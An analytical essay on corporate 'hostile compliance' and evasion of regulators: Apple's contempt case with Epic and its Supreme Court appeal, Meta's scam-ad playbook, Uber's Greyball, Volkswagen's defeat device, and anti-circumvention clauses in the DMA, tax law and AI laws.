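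Some customers give up on the way to the website, a loss Apple's staff called breakage. If a share b of buyers drops out, a free link earns the developer an average of $9.50 × (1 − b) per intended sale, which is more than the $7.00 from an in-app purchase until b reaches about 26%. Apple's staff made a similar calculation for free links, with breakage between 0% and 25%. They told executives that beyond a certain level of breakage, which the ruling also blacks out, developers would "reach a tipping point" and do better with Apple's own system. With the 27% commission and 5% payment costs, developers do better with Apple's system even if no customers drop out.

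The result depends on the assumed payment costs. At 3%, the developer would keep $7.00 either way, and a developer with lower costs would gain slightly from the link. But Kunal Vij, a senior finance manager at Apple, agreed in court that on Apple's figures a link-out at 27% would cost every developer more than an in-app purchase at 30%.

Apple's one serious answer to this was that the commission applied only to purchases within seven days of a user following the link. Matthew Fischer, the head of the App Store, testified that later purchases would bring the effective rate down to about 18%. At that rate the developer in the example would keep $7.70, and the link would be worthwhile unless more than about 9% of buyers dropped out. Apple's witnesses also pointed out that some of their models had assumed a commission with no time limit, which would make those forecasts too pessimistic. But the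 judge found no evidence that Apple had relied on the 18% figure when it set the rate. A developer whose customers buy once, right after following the link, would still pay the full 27%.

### Making the links harder to use

Apple's rules also made breakage more likely. Developers could not place a link on any page where users bought things through Apple, although Schiller acknowledged that users would find it most useful while looking at prices. Developers also had to choose the link's wording from five templates, so they could not advertise, for instance, extra content available only on their websites.

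Apple also barred developers from using ordinary buttons, allowing only what it called the "plain button" style, essentially a line of text with a small icon. In May 2023, Apple's staff had written that the injunction entitled developers to buttons and not just blue links. When the judge asked Fischer for any reason for the rule other than stifling competition, he could not think of one. Schiller later said Apple wanted the links to look like the internet links people were used to.

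Apple also required the link to use a fixed web address, so it could not log users in automatically or take them to the item they wanted. Schiller defended this as a privacy measure, because a changeable address can carry information about users to the website without their knowledge. The risk is real, but Apple generally allowed changeable addresses elsewhere in apps and banned them only for links to outside purchases.

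Apple showed users a full-screen warning every time they followed a link. While drafting one version in 2021, an Apple employee suggested the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". Another recommended naming the developer instead of the app to make the warning "even worse", and Apple did so. Rafael Onak, who managed the writing team, testified that "scary" was a professional term for getting a user's attention. The judge did not find this credible. Tim Cook asked for a line explaining that Apple's privacy and security standards did not apply to purchases on the web. That line is accurate, and a reasonable company might want to include it, but Apple required no warning when an app sent users to an outside payment service for physical goods.

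Large developers in Apple's video and news programmes had a further reason to avoid links, because using one would raise their commission on all in-app sales from the usual 15% to 30%. Vij told a colleague in a private message that Apple's argument for this rule was "weak". Oliver replied that the programmes had special requirements that justified it. The judge did not count the rule as a violation in itself.

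Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The judge treated the study of breakage as a search for the amount of friction that would make links unprofitable, but any company forecasting its revenue would need to estimate how many customers might drop out, whatever it planned to do. The staff's messages about frightening users are harder to explain innocently, though junior employees sometimes joke about their work. The evidence on the button rule is worse for Apple, because its staff had written down what the injunction required and the company then did something else.

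### Dissent, a consultants' report and false testimony

Schiller had attended the whole trial and read the 180-page decision, unlike Maestri and Alex Roman, the vice-president of finance, who had done neither. Schiller testified that he had questioned whether the injunction allowed a commission. In a June 2023 email, he wrote, "clearly I am not on team commission/fee". This evidence shows that Apple's leaders knew about the legal risk, but it also suggests that people inside Apple saw the legal question as open, which helps the company's claim that its reading was arguable.

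An email of 15 June helps explain the finance team's preference. Staff had considered lower rates but "struggled to land on ironclad pricing rationales" for them. They worried that lower rates would undermine Apple's defence of its commissions in other countries and make it seem to value its technology less. According to the email, a lower rate also "just makes us less money".

At the first hearing on Epic's complaint, in May 2024, Apple's witnesses testified that Apple had based its commission on a report by Analysis Group, a consulting firm. The report estimated that Apple's platform technology was worth up to 30% of a developer's revenue, its tools and services 3% to 16%, its distribution 4% to 14%, and its help in finding customers 5% to 14%. But the report was dated January 2024, six months after Apple had chosen the rate. The slides for the July 2023 meeting mention an Analysis Group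 report, but the judge found no reference to the study in the materials for the earlier meetings. She concluded that the study played no material part in the decision and called Apple's reliance on it "a sham".

Roman testified that Apple did not know what fee it would charge until 16 January 2024, the day it announced the new terms. He also denied that Apple had looked at comparable services to estimate developers' outside payment costs. The judge found both statements false and wrote that Roman had "outright lied under oath". She accepted that a decision is technically not final until a company makes it, but found that Apple had settled the main terms in July 2023. Neither Apple nor its lawyers corrected the testimony. The judge asked federal prosecutors to investigate Apple and Roman for possible criminal contempt, but took no position on whether they should bring charges.

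### How the documents came out

The judge had none of these documents at the first hearing, which lasted six days. The testimony made her suspect that Apple was withholding important information and had invented its reasons afterwards, so she ordered it to hand over all its documents about how it had decided to comply.

By the end of September 2024, Apple had reviewed 1.5 million documents and produced about 89,000. It claimed legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, over all or part of another 57,000, more than a third of the relevant documents. A second judge examined 11 examples that Epic had challenged and largely rejected Apple's claims. Apple then offered to review all 57,000 again and eventually withdrew about 42% of its claims. At a second hearing, in February 2025, Epic questioned Apple's employees about the disclosed material, and Apple called no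 witnesses of its own.

Many of the disputed documents were business analysis that carried a lawyer's name. One of Apple's in-house lawyers asked colleagues to change the label on a set of slides to "Prepared at the Request of External Counsel". The lawyer said the outside lawyers needed the work to defend Apple's compliance, but the court found that most of the content was not legal advice.

Apple blamed its document-review contractors, the short deadline and Epic's broad search requests. The judge replied that almost all the supposed mistakes had led Apple to withhold too much. She ordered Apple to pay for the outside reviewers the two companies had hired to check its claims, and to cover Epic's legal fees on the issue. Apple had overclaimed on a very large scale, but many of its claims were valid. In an early count, the reviewers had upheld about 89% of the claims it still maintained.

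The dispute also took time. Apple's terms had been in force for more than 15 months when the judge ruled against them, and she concluded that delay had benefited Apple. In the simple model of when hostile compliance is profitable, a fight over documents increases T, the number of months a firm keeps its extra profit.

### Apple's account

Apple maintains that it did what the injunction required. It removed the rule that the judge had found unfair, so developers could include links and tell customers about other ways to pay. The injunction did not mention commissions. The appeals court acknowledged this but still upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. Apple also points out that the judge said in 2021 that it was entitled to charge for its intellectual property. It argues that even a Fortnite costume bought on Epic's website is useful only because of the iPhone's screen and chips, Apple's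 development tools and the App Store.

Apple also argues that the judge spent days investigating what executives had privately intended when she should have asked what the injunction's text prohibited. If Epic thought the commission was too high, it could have asked the court to change the injunction. A company has a legitimate complaint if it can be held in contempt for an intention it never acted on or for breaking an unwritten rule.

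But Apple's right to payment for its technology is a better defence for charging some commission than for charging 27%. It does not explain why Apple chose a rate that it expected to leave developers worse off, without first working out what the technology was worth. The commission therefore looks like hostile compliance. Apple had a serious argument about the wording, and hardly any developers used the links, as its staff had predicted.

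The defence is much weaker for the restrictions on buttons and wording, which are closer to an ordinary breach because the injunction explicitly mentioned buttons and calls to action. Apple argued that it was regulating them, not prohibiting them. The judge thought this was perhaps literally true but called it gamesmanship, and found that the restrictions explicitly conflicted with her order.

### Meta's leaked documents

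Leaks can reveal a firm's plans without a lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), first published in December 2025, is based on internal documents from Meta's finance, legal, policy and safety teams.

In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff knew that officials were checking for scams in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found.

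Meta's staff wrote that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end of the campaign, they had gone four days without finding a scam. A prominent Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the decline. Japan did not require verification, though Reuters did not establish that the campaign caused that decision. The staff thought the campaign had worked well enough to repeat elsewhere, and made lists of keywords for other countries "to mimic what regulators may search for".

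Andy Stone, a spokesperson for Meta, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year, and denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

Deleting these ads protected some users, as Stone says, but it also made the library a worse guide to the rest of the platform. As a hypothetical example, if Meta carried 10,000 scam ads in a country and regulators' usual searches found 500 of them, deleting those 500 would leave the searches with no results but cut the total by only 5%. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater". He left in 2023, before the campaign in Japan, so this is an expert's opinion of the documents, not an eyewitness account.

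The Japanese campaign doesn't quite fit the definition of hostile compliance, because Meta had no verification rule to comply with. Preventing a rule is closer to lobbying. The same conduct would be closer to hostile compliance in the EU, where the DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable public archive of their ads.

The leaked documents also describe how to stall when a government is considering mandatory verification. Under this guidance, Meta should offer a voluntary scheme about a year before the requirement would take effect and ask the regulator to let it run. After six months, it should start verifying "new and risky" advertisers. If the government mandates verification anyway, staff should keep asking for an extension. Meta had estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion to set up and could cost up to 4.8% of its revenue, though it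 could introduce the checks in any country in under six weeks.

In Taiwan, by contrast, Meta gave in to regulators. They first asked it to verify financial advertisers. Meta requested more time, and the regulators, dissatisfied with its progress, then required it to verify all advertisers. According to the documents, they threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply before the deadline. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96%. In Meta's own tests, which measured only the immediate effect of verification in such markets, the fall was up to 29%. Meta's systems also redirected much of the blocked advertising to users in other countries.

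An earlier story, from November 2025, shows Meta's staff comparing fines with revenue more directly. It appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the reporters' prize-winning work on Meta. In a document from November 2024, staff estimated that Meta received $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, and wrote that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to another document, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, which is less than those ads brought in every two months.

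This comparison by Meta's own staff is much like that of gT with pF, except that the $3.5 billion is revenue, not profit. The staff also wrote that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy and said the documents gave "a selective view". A related estimate was that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned ads. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" but would not provide a corrected figure.

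The leaks may lead to fuller disclosure. The *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), which began a lawsuit against Meta in May, draws on Reuters' reporting. Its claims are only allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that haven't leaked.

### Uber's Greyball

In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to identify officials who posed as passengers to gather evidence that Uber's service broke local taxi laws. The security and technology website OODA Loop quotes the newspaper's findings that Uber used Greyball and other methods to evade the authorities in cities including Boston, Paris and Las Vegas. Uber's legal team had approved the tool, which dated from as early as 2014 and was part of a wider programme against people who broke Uber's terms of service or misused its app.

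Within days, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, announced that the company would prohibit the use of Greyball against local regulators (DW, *Uber bans secret deception tool*, 2017). He said the change would take some time to implement fully.

Using the tool on inspectors prevented them from collecting evidence, so this was closer to concealing a breach than to hostile compliance. Uber could still argue that a company may refuse customers who break its terms. The lawyers' approval shows that the programme was not the work of a few rogue engineers, though the lawyers may not have known about every use of it. An inspector who failed to get a ride would have had little chance of working out why unless someone with inside knowledge explained it.

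### The limits of internal evidence

Internal documents are most useful for proving what a firm knew. In January 2024, anyone could have worked through the $10 sale and concluded that Apple's links would attract few developers, but Apple could have replied that it expected something different. Its forecasts from 2023 rule that out and make an honest mistake very unlikely.

Intent is harder to establish than knowledge. A forecast shows that a firm knew what would probably happen, but not that it wanted that result. The best evidence of intent is a choice between alternatives, such as Apple's decision to combine two sets of burdens that its staff had proposed separately. Hostile compliance requires only knowledge, so a forecast can be enough if the decision-makers saw it.

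The documents are weaker evidence of what a design did to users or competitors. Staff can misjudge the market, and may exaggerate a threat to revenue to win an internal argument. Only the later figures confirmed Apple's forecast of low take-up.

This kind of evidence is also rare. Apple put its own costs in the Epic litigation at about $83 million by October 2023, before the contempt proceedings began, and very few app developers could afford a case like that. The documents emerged only because the judge doubted Apple's witnesses. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common hostile compliance is, since they come from firms that faced a determined opponent or had employees willing to leak.

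Internal evidence also usually arrives late. Apple chose its commission in July 2023, but the court did not hear how it had actually made that decision until February 2025. Greyball was in use for about three years before the public learned of it. By then a firm may have earned most of what it hoped to.

People also see only the documents that someone has chosen. Epic picked the first 1,000 documents for priority review in its case, and naturally looked for those that would hurt Apple. Reuters depended on what its sources provided. Meta's complaint about selective evidence is reasonable in principle, but Meta holds the rest of the documents and could publish those that support its account. A court protects better against selective evidence because the accused firm can submit its own documents and question the other side's witnesses.

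Finally, firms learn from cases like these to be more careful about what they write. Apple's staff were already doing this in 2023, when they reused material from a 2022 presentation about the EU's DMA for the US injunction. The presentation had described the discounted video and news programmes as a way to keep developers on Apple's payment system. In the new version, staff left that out and wrote about maintaining a high standard of user experience. The court discovered the change only because it had both versions.

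Firms also take a risk when they don't write their reasons down. When Schiller suggested that Apple might have had other reasons for its restrictions, the judge replied that any important reason would probably appear somewhere in the documents. She treated the absence of a security concern from those documents as evidence that Apple had invented the concern later. A careful firm could therefore record respectable reasons from the start instead of hiring consultants to supply them afterwards.

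## Whether a firm can be punished for defeating a rule's purpose

Apple's 27% commission kept developers from using links, but the injunction Apple was responding to did not mention commissions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in December 2025 that a court can hold a firm in contempt for conduct that its order never named. The Supreme Court is now reviewing that ruling. Legislators can also settle the question in advance by making effectiveness part of the legal duty, as the EU did in the DMA.

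### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Courts use civil contempt to make a party obey an order or to compensate whoever the disobedience harmed. To punish past disobedience, they must use criminal contempt, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt and sometimes a jury.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion, which Apple reprints in its petition, relies on the court's 2014 decision involving the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd. A court had ordered the group to stay at least 500 yards from certain whaling ships. The group then transferred assets to a separate entity that could carry on as before. The Ninth Circuit upheld a contempt finding, reasoning that a party can violate the spirit of an injunction without breaking its strict letter.

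In Apple's case, the court held that judges may consider an injunction's spirit when a party adopts a "dubiously literal" reading, especially one meant to evade the order's goals. The court warned that injunctions would otherwise "spring loopholes", and the winning side would keep returning to court to close them.

The court also relied on the wording of the injunction, which barred Apple from "prohibiting" developers from including links. One dictionary meaning of "prohibit" is to "severely hinder". A fee so high that no rational developer would offer a link works like a ban. The judges compared the commission to Maryland's attempt to tax the national bank, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1819 because a power to tax could become a power to destroy.

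The court also found that Apple's design rules on buttons and on the five wording templates broke the letter of the injunction. It assumed that the warning screen, the ban on links near in-app purchases, and the fixed web addresses complied with the letter, but found that they violated the spirit.

A party can sometimes avoid contempt by showing that it acted on a good-faith and reasonable reading of the order. The court thought Apple's reading was unreasonable, and added that bad faith would defeat the defence even if the reading had been reasonable. A firm that knowingly defeats an order's purpose will struggle to show good faith, so even a reasonable reading of the order may not protect it.

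But the Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judge's permanent ban on all commissions for outside purchases. The ban resembled a criminal punishment because Apple could not have ended it by obeying the injunction. The court held that the injunction barred only "prohibitive" commissions, and conceded in a footnote that the injunction's text "does not address commissions at all".

The court sent the case back for the judge to decide what Apple may charge. It recommended a fee covering the costs genuinely needed to handle the links and some payment for the intellectual property the links directly use, but nothing for security and privacy features. It said Apple should charge nothing until the judge approves a fee. It also let Apple stop developers from displaying their own payment links more prominently than Apple's.

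### Apple's objections and Epic's answers

Apple's main objection is that it had no fair notice. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court said that people under an injunction must receive "explicit notice" of what it outlaws before a court can hold them in contempt. Apple says that nobody would read an order not to prohibit links as a limit on commissions.

In its brief opposing Supreme Court review, Epic Games (2026) replies that the word "prohibiting" gave Apple enough notice, just as an order against selling alcohol to minors covers beer without mentioning it. Epic also cites *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), in which a company under an order to obey a federal wage law had devised new ways of breaking it. The Supreme Court held that the company was not immune from contempt merely because the order had not named its scheme. A company unsure what an order allows can ask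 the judge.

Apple's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* distinguishes *McComb* by what each injunction covered. The order in that case banned any practice that violated the wage law, whereas the order against Apple specifically concerned buttons, links and other calls to action. Apple argues that Epic has rewritten this order as a general ban on anything that discourages outside purchases.

Epic's beer comparison is imperfect because beer is always alcohol, whereas a commission hinders links only if it is high enough, and the injunction gave no figure. An honest company could not have worked out from the text whether 15% or 20% was lawful. That uncertainty would be a good defence for a company that had picked a rate near the limit, but it is a poor one for Apple, whose staff expected hardly any developers to use links at 27% and which never asked the judge whether the rate was allowed.

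Apple's second argument rests on Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires an injunction to "state its terms specifically" and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. Apple says that punishing a violation of an order's spirit makes this requirement pointless. The Ninth Circuit answered that the rule governs what an order must contain and does not limit what a judge may consult when interpreting it. Citing *McComb* again, Epic adds that general wording is often necessary when a party has already shown a tendency to break the law.

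The Ninth Circuit is probably right about Rule 65, because no judge could list every price, layout and technical setting that might make a link useless. But the more an order relies on general words, the stronger the objection that it didn't give the firm fair notice of what was prohibited.

Apple also argues that federal appeals courts disagree, with the First, Second, Third and Fifth Circuits requiring an order's text to forbid the precise conduct. Its best example comes from the Fifth Circuit, where a judge had blocked the Interior Department's moratorium on offshore drilling. The department soon issued another with the same scope, and the judge held the department in contempt for evading the order. The Fifth Circuit reversed in 2013, finding that the new moratorium did not violate the injunction as drafted and reasonably interpreted, even if the department had always meant to bring the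 moratorium back.

Epic denies that the conflict is real. It notes that the Fifth Circuit disagreed with the drilling companies about the order's purpose, and that the same opinion allows courts to address conduct an order does not expressly forbid. Epic's best example is a Third Circuit case about Arthur Treacher's, a restaurant franchise. A judge had ordered the franchisor to stop interfering with a franchisee's supplies. The franchisor then dropped the distributor that provided 90% of those supplies, and the Third Circuit upheld a contempt finding even though the order did not explicitly bar this.

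These cases are more alike than either company admits, since nearly all the courts consider an order's purpose when they interpret its words. They differ on what to do when the words don't settle the question. The First Circuit's rule that an order's words must clearly forbid "the precise conduct" is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's rule, and Apple would have had a much better chance in the First Circuit.

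The last dispute is about what a judge should do when an order has a gap. Apple says the judge should modify the order for the future, because contempt carries a stigma and leaves the judge whose order was disobeyed to investigate, decide and impose the sanction. Epic replies that the judge could therefore have imposed the same limits by modifying the order, so the contempt finding made no practical difference.

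That answer helps Epic in this case but is hard to reconcile with its wider argument. If a court could only modify its order, a firm could keep whatever it earned before the judge closed the gap, then look for another. In *McComb*, the Supreme Court warned about this sequence of new schemes and new orders. But contempt deters it only if the sanction reaches past conduct, and so far the sanctions on Apple's commission have mostly controlled its future conduct. The Ninth Circuit doubted that anyone could calculate compensation for Epic, because nobody knows how many developers would have linked to Epic's store.

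### The Supreme Court case

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear one of the two questions Apple had raised. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) states the question as whether a party can be held in civil contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction is "silent as to the conduct upon which contempt is based", or only if the order "clearly and unambiguously proscribes the precise conduct at issue". The Court declined to consider whether the injunction should protect every developer or only Epic, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling on that point stands.

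The question assumes that the injunction did not address Apple's conduct, which Epic disputes. The Ninth Circuit's opinion partly supports both sides. Its discussion of the commission relies on the word "prohibit" and never mentions the injunction's spirit, but a footnote says that the spirit covers prohibitive commissions and the text covers no commissions at all. If the justices accept Epic's reading, they could uphold the contempt finding without deciding when violating an injunction's spirit is enough for contempt on its own.

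In its main brief, filed on 14 September, Apple argued that a court should not punish it for violating an injunction's "spirit" (Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). Epic replied on 13 November that there was "no fair ground of doubt" that Apple had deliberately circumvented the order. It added that Apple's standard would produce an endless game of "whack-a-mole" (Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*).

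The phrase about doubt comes from *Taggart*, the case Apple cites on notice, and may give the Court a middle course. A judge applying it would ask whether a reasonable company could have doubted that the order forbade its conduct. This test would protect firms from unexpected punishment without requiring the order to list every way of evading it.

The federal government filed a brief supporting neither side. According to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026), the government agreed with Apple that violating an injunction's spirit is not the proper standard for contempt.

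Utah led 31 other states and the District of Columbia in a brief for Epic on 20 November. They argued that companies must not be able to evade court orders by slightly changing their practices, and that a weaker contempt power could hamper the states' own competition cases (IANS, *32 US states back Epic in Supreme Court fight over Apple payment rules*, 2026). Spotify and Microsoft also want the Court to uphold the contempt ruling (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026). Both could save money by sending customers to their own payment pages. The Court can learn more from the states' support, because they have to enforce injunctions against companies of every kind.

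The U.S. Supreme Court will hear argument on 11 January 2027, according to its docket (*Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Meanwhile, the trial court can continue working out what fee Apple may charge. In August, Justice Elena Kagan paused the trial court's proceedings for about a day, then refused Apple's request for a longer stay. Apple proposed a 15% commission the same day (Law360, *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*).

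On the $10 sale used earlier, with payment costs of 5%, a 15% commission would leave the developer $8.00, compared with $7.00 from an in-app purchase at 30%. The developer would earn more through the link if fewer than 12.5% of buyers dropped out after following it. So a 15% commission would probably not be prohibitive for a developer with those costs, but it could exceed what the Ninth Circuit's cost-based recommendation allows.

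### The DMA's duty to be effective

The DMA's text addresses much of this problem. Article 8 requires a gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate compliance" with its main obligations, using measures that are "effective in achieving the objectives" of the law and the particular obligation. A gatekeeper that follows the wording of an obligation without achieving these objectives has therefore broken the law. The gatekeeper must also show that its measures work, whereas Epic had to prove contempt by clear and convincing evidence.

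Article 13, the DMA's anti-circumvention clause, forbids a company to split up its services to stay below the size thresholds for gatekeepers. It also bars gatekeepers from any behaviour that "undermines effective compliance", through contracts, prices, technology or the design of a screen. Another paragraph of the article forbids making users' choices "unduly difficult", for instance by presenting them in a way that is not neutral, a description that closely fits Apple's American warning screen.

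The DMA's general ban on undermining compliance depends on the effect of a firm's behaviour, so the Commission does not need documents showing that the firm planned it. The Commission can also specify what a gatekeeper must do, which gives the firm notice before any penalty for disobeying those instructions. The Commission's 2025 decisions against Apple and Meta were early tests of the law.

Effectiveness clauses still leave room for argument about what counts as effective. If 2% of users choose a rival's service, the gatekeeper can say that the other 98% prefer its own. The parties then argue about figures and forecasts instead of the meaning of words, and the gatekeeper usually has the best data. An effectiveness clause makes a regulator more likely to win, but it may not shorten the case.

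### What tax law suggests

Tax authorities have used rules like this for much longer. A general anti-avoidance rule lets them cancel a tax benefit when a scheme fits the words of the law but abuses its purpose. Canada introduced one in 1988.

The Supreme Court of Canada applied it in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). A struggling company had about C$90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions, which a profitable business could use to reduce its tax. Canadian law cancelled such losses if someone acquired control of the company, which generally meant a majority of the votes. An investment firm used a contract to get much of the power of control without acquiring that majority. The court held that this defeated the restriction's purpose and denied the deductions. The scheme closely resembles the British orphan subsidiary.

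*Deans Knight* shows that a court can apply a purpose-based rule to a carefully designed scheme. It is much weaker evidence that such rules deter anyone, partly because schemes that advisers abandon seldom become public. The arrangement dated from 2008, when the rule was already 20 years old, and the final ruling came 15 years later.

Penalties help explain why people still try tax avoidance schemes. Suppose a scheme saves an amount B in tax, and the authority defeats it with probability p. If a defeated taxpayer only has to pay the tax originally due, the expected gain before interest and legal fees is (1 − p)B, which is positive unless defeat is certain. Canada's rule had no penalty of its own until 2024, when Parliament added one of 25% of the tax benefit, with exceptions such as for schemes the taxpayer discloses. The expected gain for an undisclosed scheme is now (1 − p)B − 0.25pB, so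 the scheme is worth trying only if the chance of defeat is below 80%. With Britain's 60% penalty, the threshold is 62.5%.

Britain's rule, introduced in 2013, protects taxpayers in another way. It applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. An independent panel gives an opinion on whether a scheme meets that test, and its published opinions have mostly favoured the tax authority. However, the authority chooses which schemes to challenge, and many milder ones don't meet such a demanding test.

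EU law has a general principle against abuse too. In the *Emsland-Stärke* case (2000), a German company claimed an export refund for starch products that it sent to Switzerland and that came straight back to the EU. The EU's Court of Justice set two conditions for abuse. The rules' purpose must not be achieved even though the firm formally meets them, and the firm must have intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining it. These are close to the conditions for hostile compliance, but they require intention, not just knowledge.

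The court added that making the company repay the refund was not a penalty and so did not need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The Apple decision makes a similar distinction between changing an injunction and finding a party in contempt. The distinction is sensible because a firm that exploited a gap has little claim to keep the proceeds, even if the rule was too vague to justify a fine.

### What AI laws contain

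The EU AI Act has no general clause like Article 13 of the DMA. Its closest equivalent is Article 80, which is much narrower and covers a provider that classifies a high-risk system as not high-risk. The authority first orders the provider to comply, but it can fine a provider that misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. Because this fine depends on the firm's purpose, an authority would usually need the firm's internal documents.

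Some of the Act's individual duties do depend on results. For example, people must be able to "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, so a reviewer who approves everything without the time or information to disagree should not satisfy the Act. But this duty covers only high-risk systems, so it does not help against a firm that avoids that category. An authority might use the general principle against abuse against such a firm, but it would probably have more success requiring the firm to comply from now on than fining it for relying on a contrived exemption.

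The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter goes further than the Act by calling for "purposive interpretation", meaning that signatories should read its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A developer that signed the chapter would find it awkward to defend a test that met the wording but measured nothing useful. However, the provision is a guide to interpretation that creates no offence of its own, and it does not bind developers that have not signed.

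California's SB 53 instead requires honesty. It bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The law counts affiliated companies' revenue towards its $500 million threshold for large developers, which makes it harder for a firm to avoid the large-developer rules by splitting up its business.

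None of this would catch a developer that published a vague framework and followed it. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, but the developer largely decides what to promise. A framework that commits a developer only to "consider appropriate safeguards" would be hard to breach, and an accurate report of compliance with it would not be misleading.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on safety frameworks, incident reports and a ban on misleading statements. Amendments in 2026 brought it closer to SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 specifically covered distillation, in which a frontier model is used to train a smaller one, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Unlike a specific rule of this kind, a general clause could also reach loopholes that the drafters did not foresee.

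### What the Supreme Court's ruling could change

If Apple wins outright, the contempt finding on its commission will probably be overturned. The findings on buttons and templates are more likely to survive because the Ninth Circuit based them on the letter of the injunction, though Apple wants the court to reconsider those too. The judge could still modify the injunction, but Apple says she would have no reason to review its commission without a contempt finding.

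Judges would also start wording injunctions more broadly. An order could forbid Apple to prevent or discourage links "directly or indirectly, including through fees", and a later commission of 27% would then violate its wording. So a ruling for Apple would help firms most under orders that already exist and in the first round of disputes over new ones, though even one round can be worth a lot of money.

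A win for Epic would make it riskier to rely on a strained reading of a federal injunction, but how much riskier depends on the Court's reasoning. If the justices decide only that a 27% commission "prohibited" links, other firms will argue that their own orders are worded differently. If the justices approve the Ninth Circuit's approach to an order's spirit, firms will have more reason to ask a judge before acting. The Court could also reject the word "spirit" and still tell judges to read an order's terms in light of its purpose.

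Neither result would decide how courts should read statutes. A regulator enforcing the AI Act or the DMA works under EU law, and the AI Act will lack a general anti-circumvention clause whichever side wins. A case under SB 53 would normally go to a California state court, which applies the state's own law of contempt. The ruling would matter more directly if a federal court ordered an AI developer to do something, for instance after a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. If the court ordered the developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully obtained data, and the developer deleted it but kept a smaller model distilled from it, the question in Apple's case would arise again.

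## What outsiders find when they test services

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The test took place on laboratory rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds, so the software could detect it from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The car ran its pollution controls fully during a test, but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

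In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable emissions-measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads in California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

The road tests showed that emissions were too high but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

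This was a concealed breach, not hostile compliance, but tests of online services have the same weakness as the laboratory test. A firm that knows exactly how it will be tested may find it cheaper to improve the result than to obey the rule. In Japan, for example, Meta's staff ran the searches that regulators were likely to run and deleted the scam ads they found. A good test is therefore hard to predict and resembles what ordinary users do.

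### How to audit a website

Testers audit online services by picking a legal duty that has a visible result, such as a button that must appear on a page. They check a sample of services and estimate how often the check gives a wrong result, usually by examining some of the services by hand.

In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used a tool that looks for cookie banners without a "reject" button. When the tool flags a banner, it is right 91.5% of the time, but it finds only 65.2% of the banners that lack the button. If 600 out of 1,000 banners lacked the button, the tool would correctly flag about 391 and wrongly flag about 36. It would report about 427 offenders instead of 600, even though most of its flags would be correct.

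### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use some of them to track people across the web. EU law requires websites to get consent for tracking cookies and to make refusing as easy as accepting. Experiments have found that more people accept when the refusal option is harder to reach, so firms have a reason to hide it.

In 2020, Nouwens and colleagues published an early automated survey, or crawl, of British websites that used consent banners from five large suppliers. About one in nine banner designs met minimal requirements, such as having no pre-ticked boxes.

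Dimova and colleagues used archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries to trace cookie banners back to 2018. Of these sites, 2,479 had a banner throughout the period. The share of those offering both an "accept" and a "reject" option rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. Despite this large increase, their tool still found no such choice on more than two thirds of the sites.

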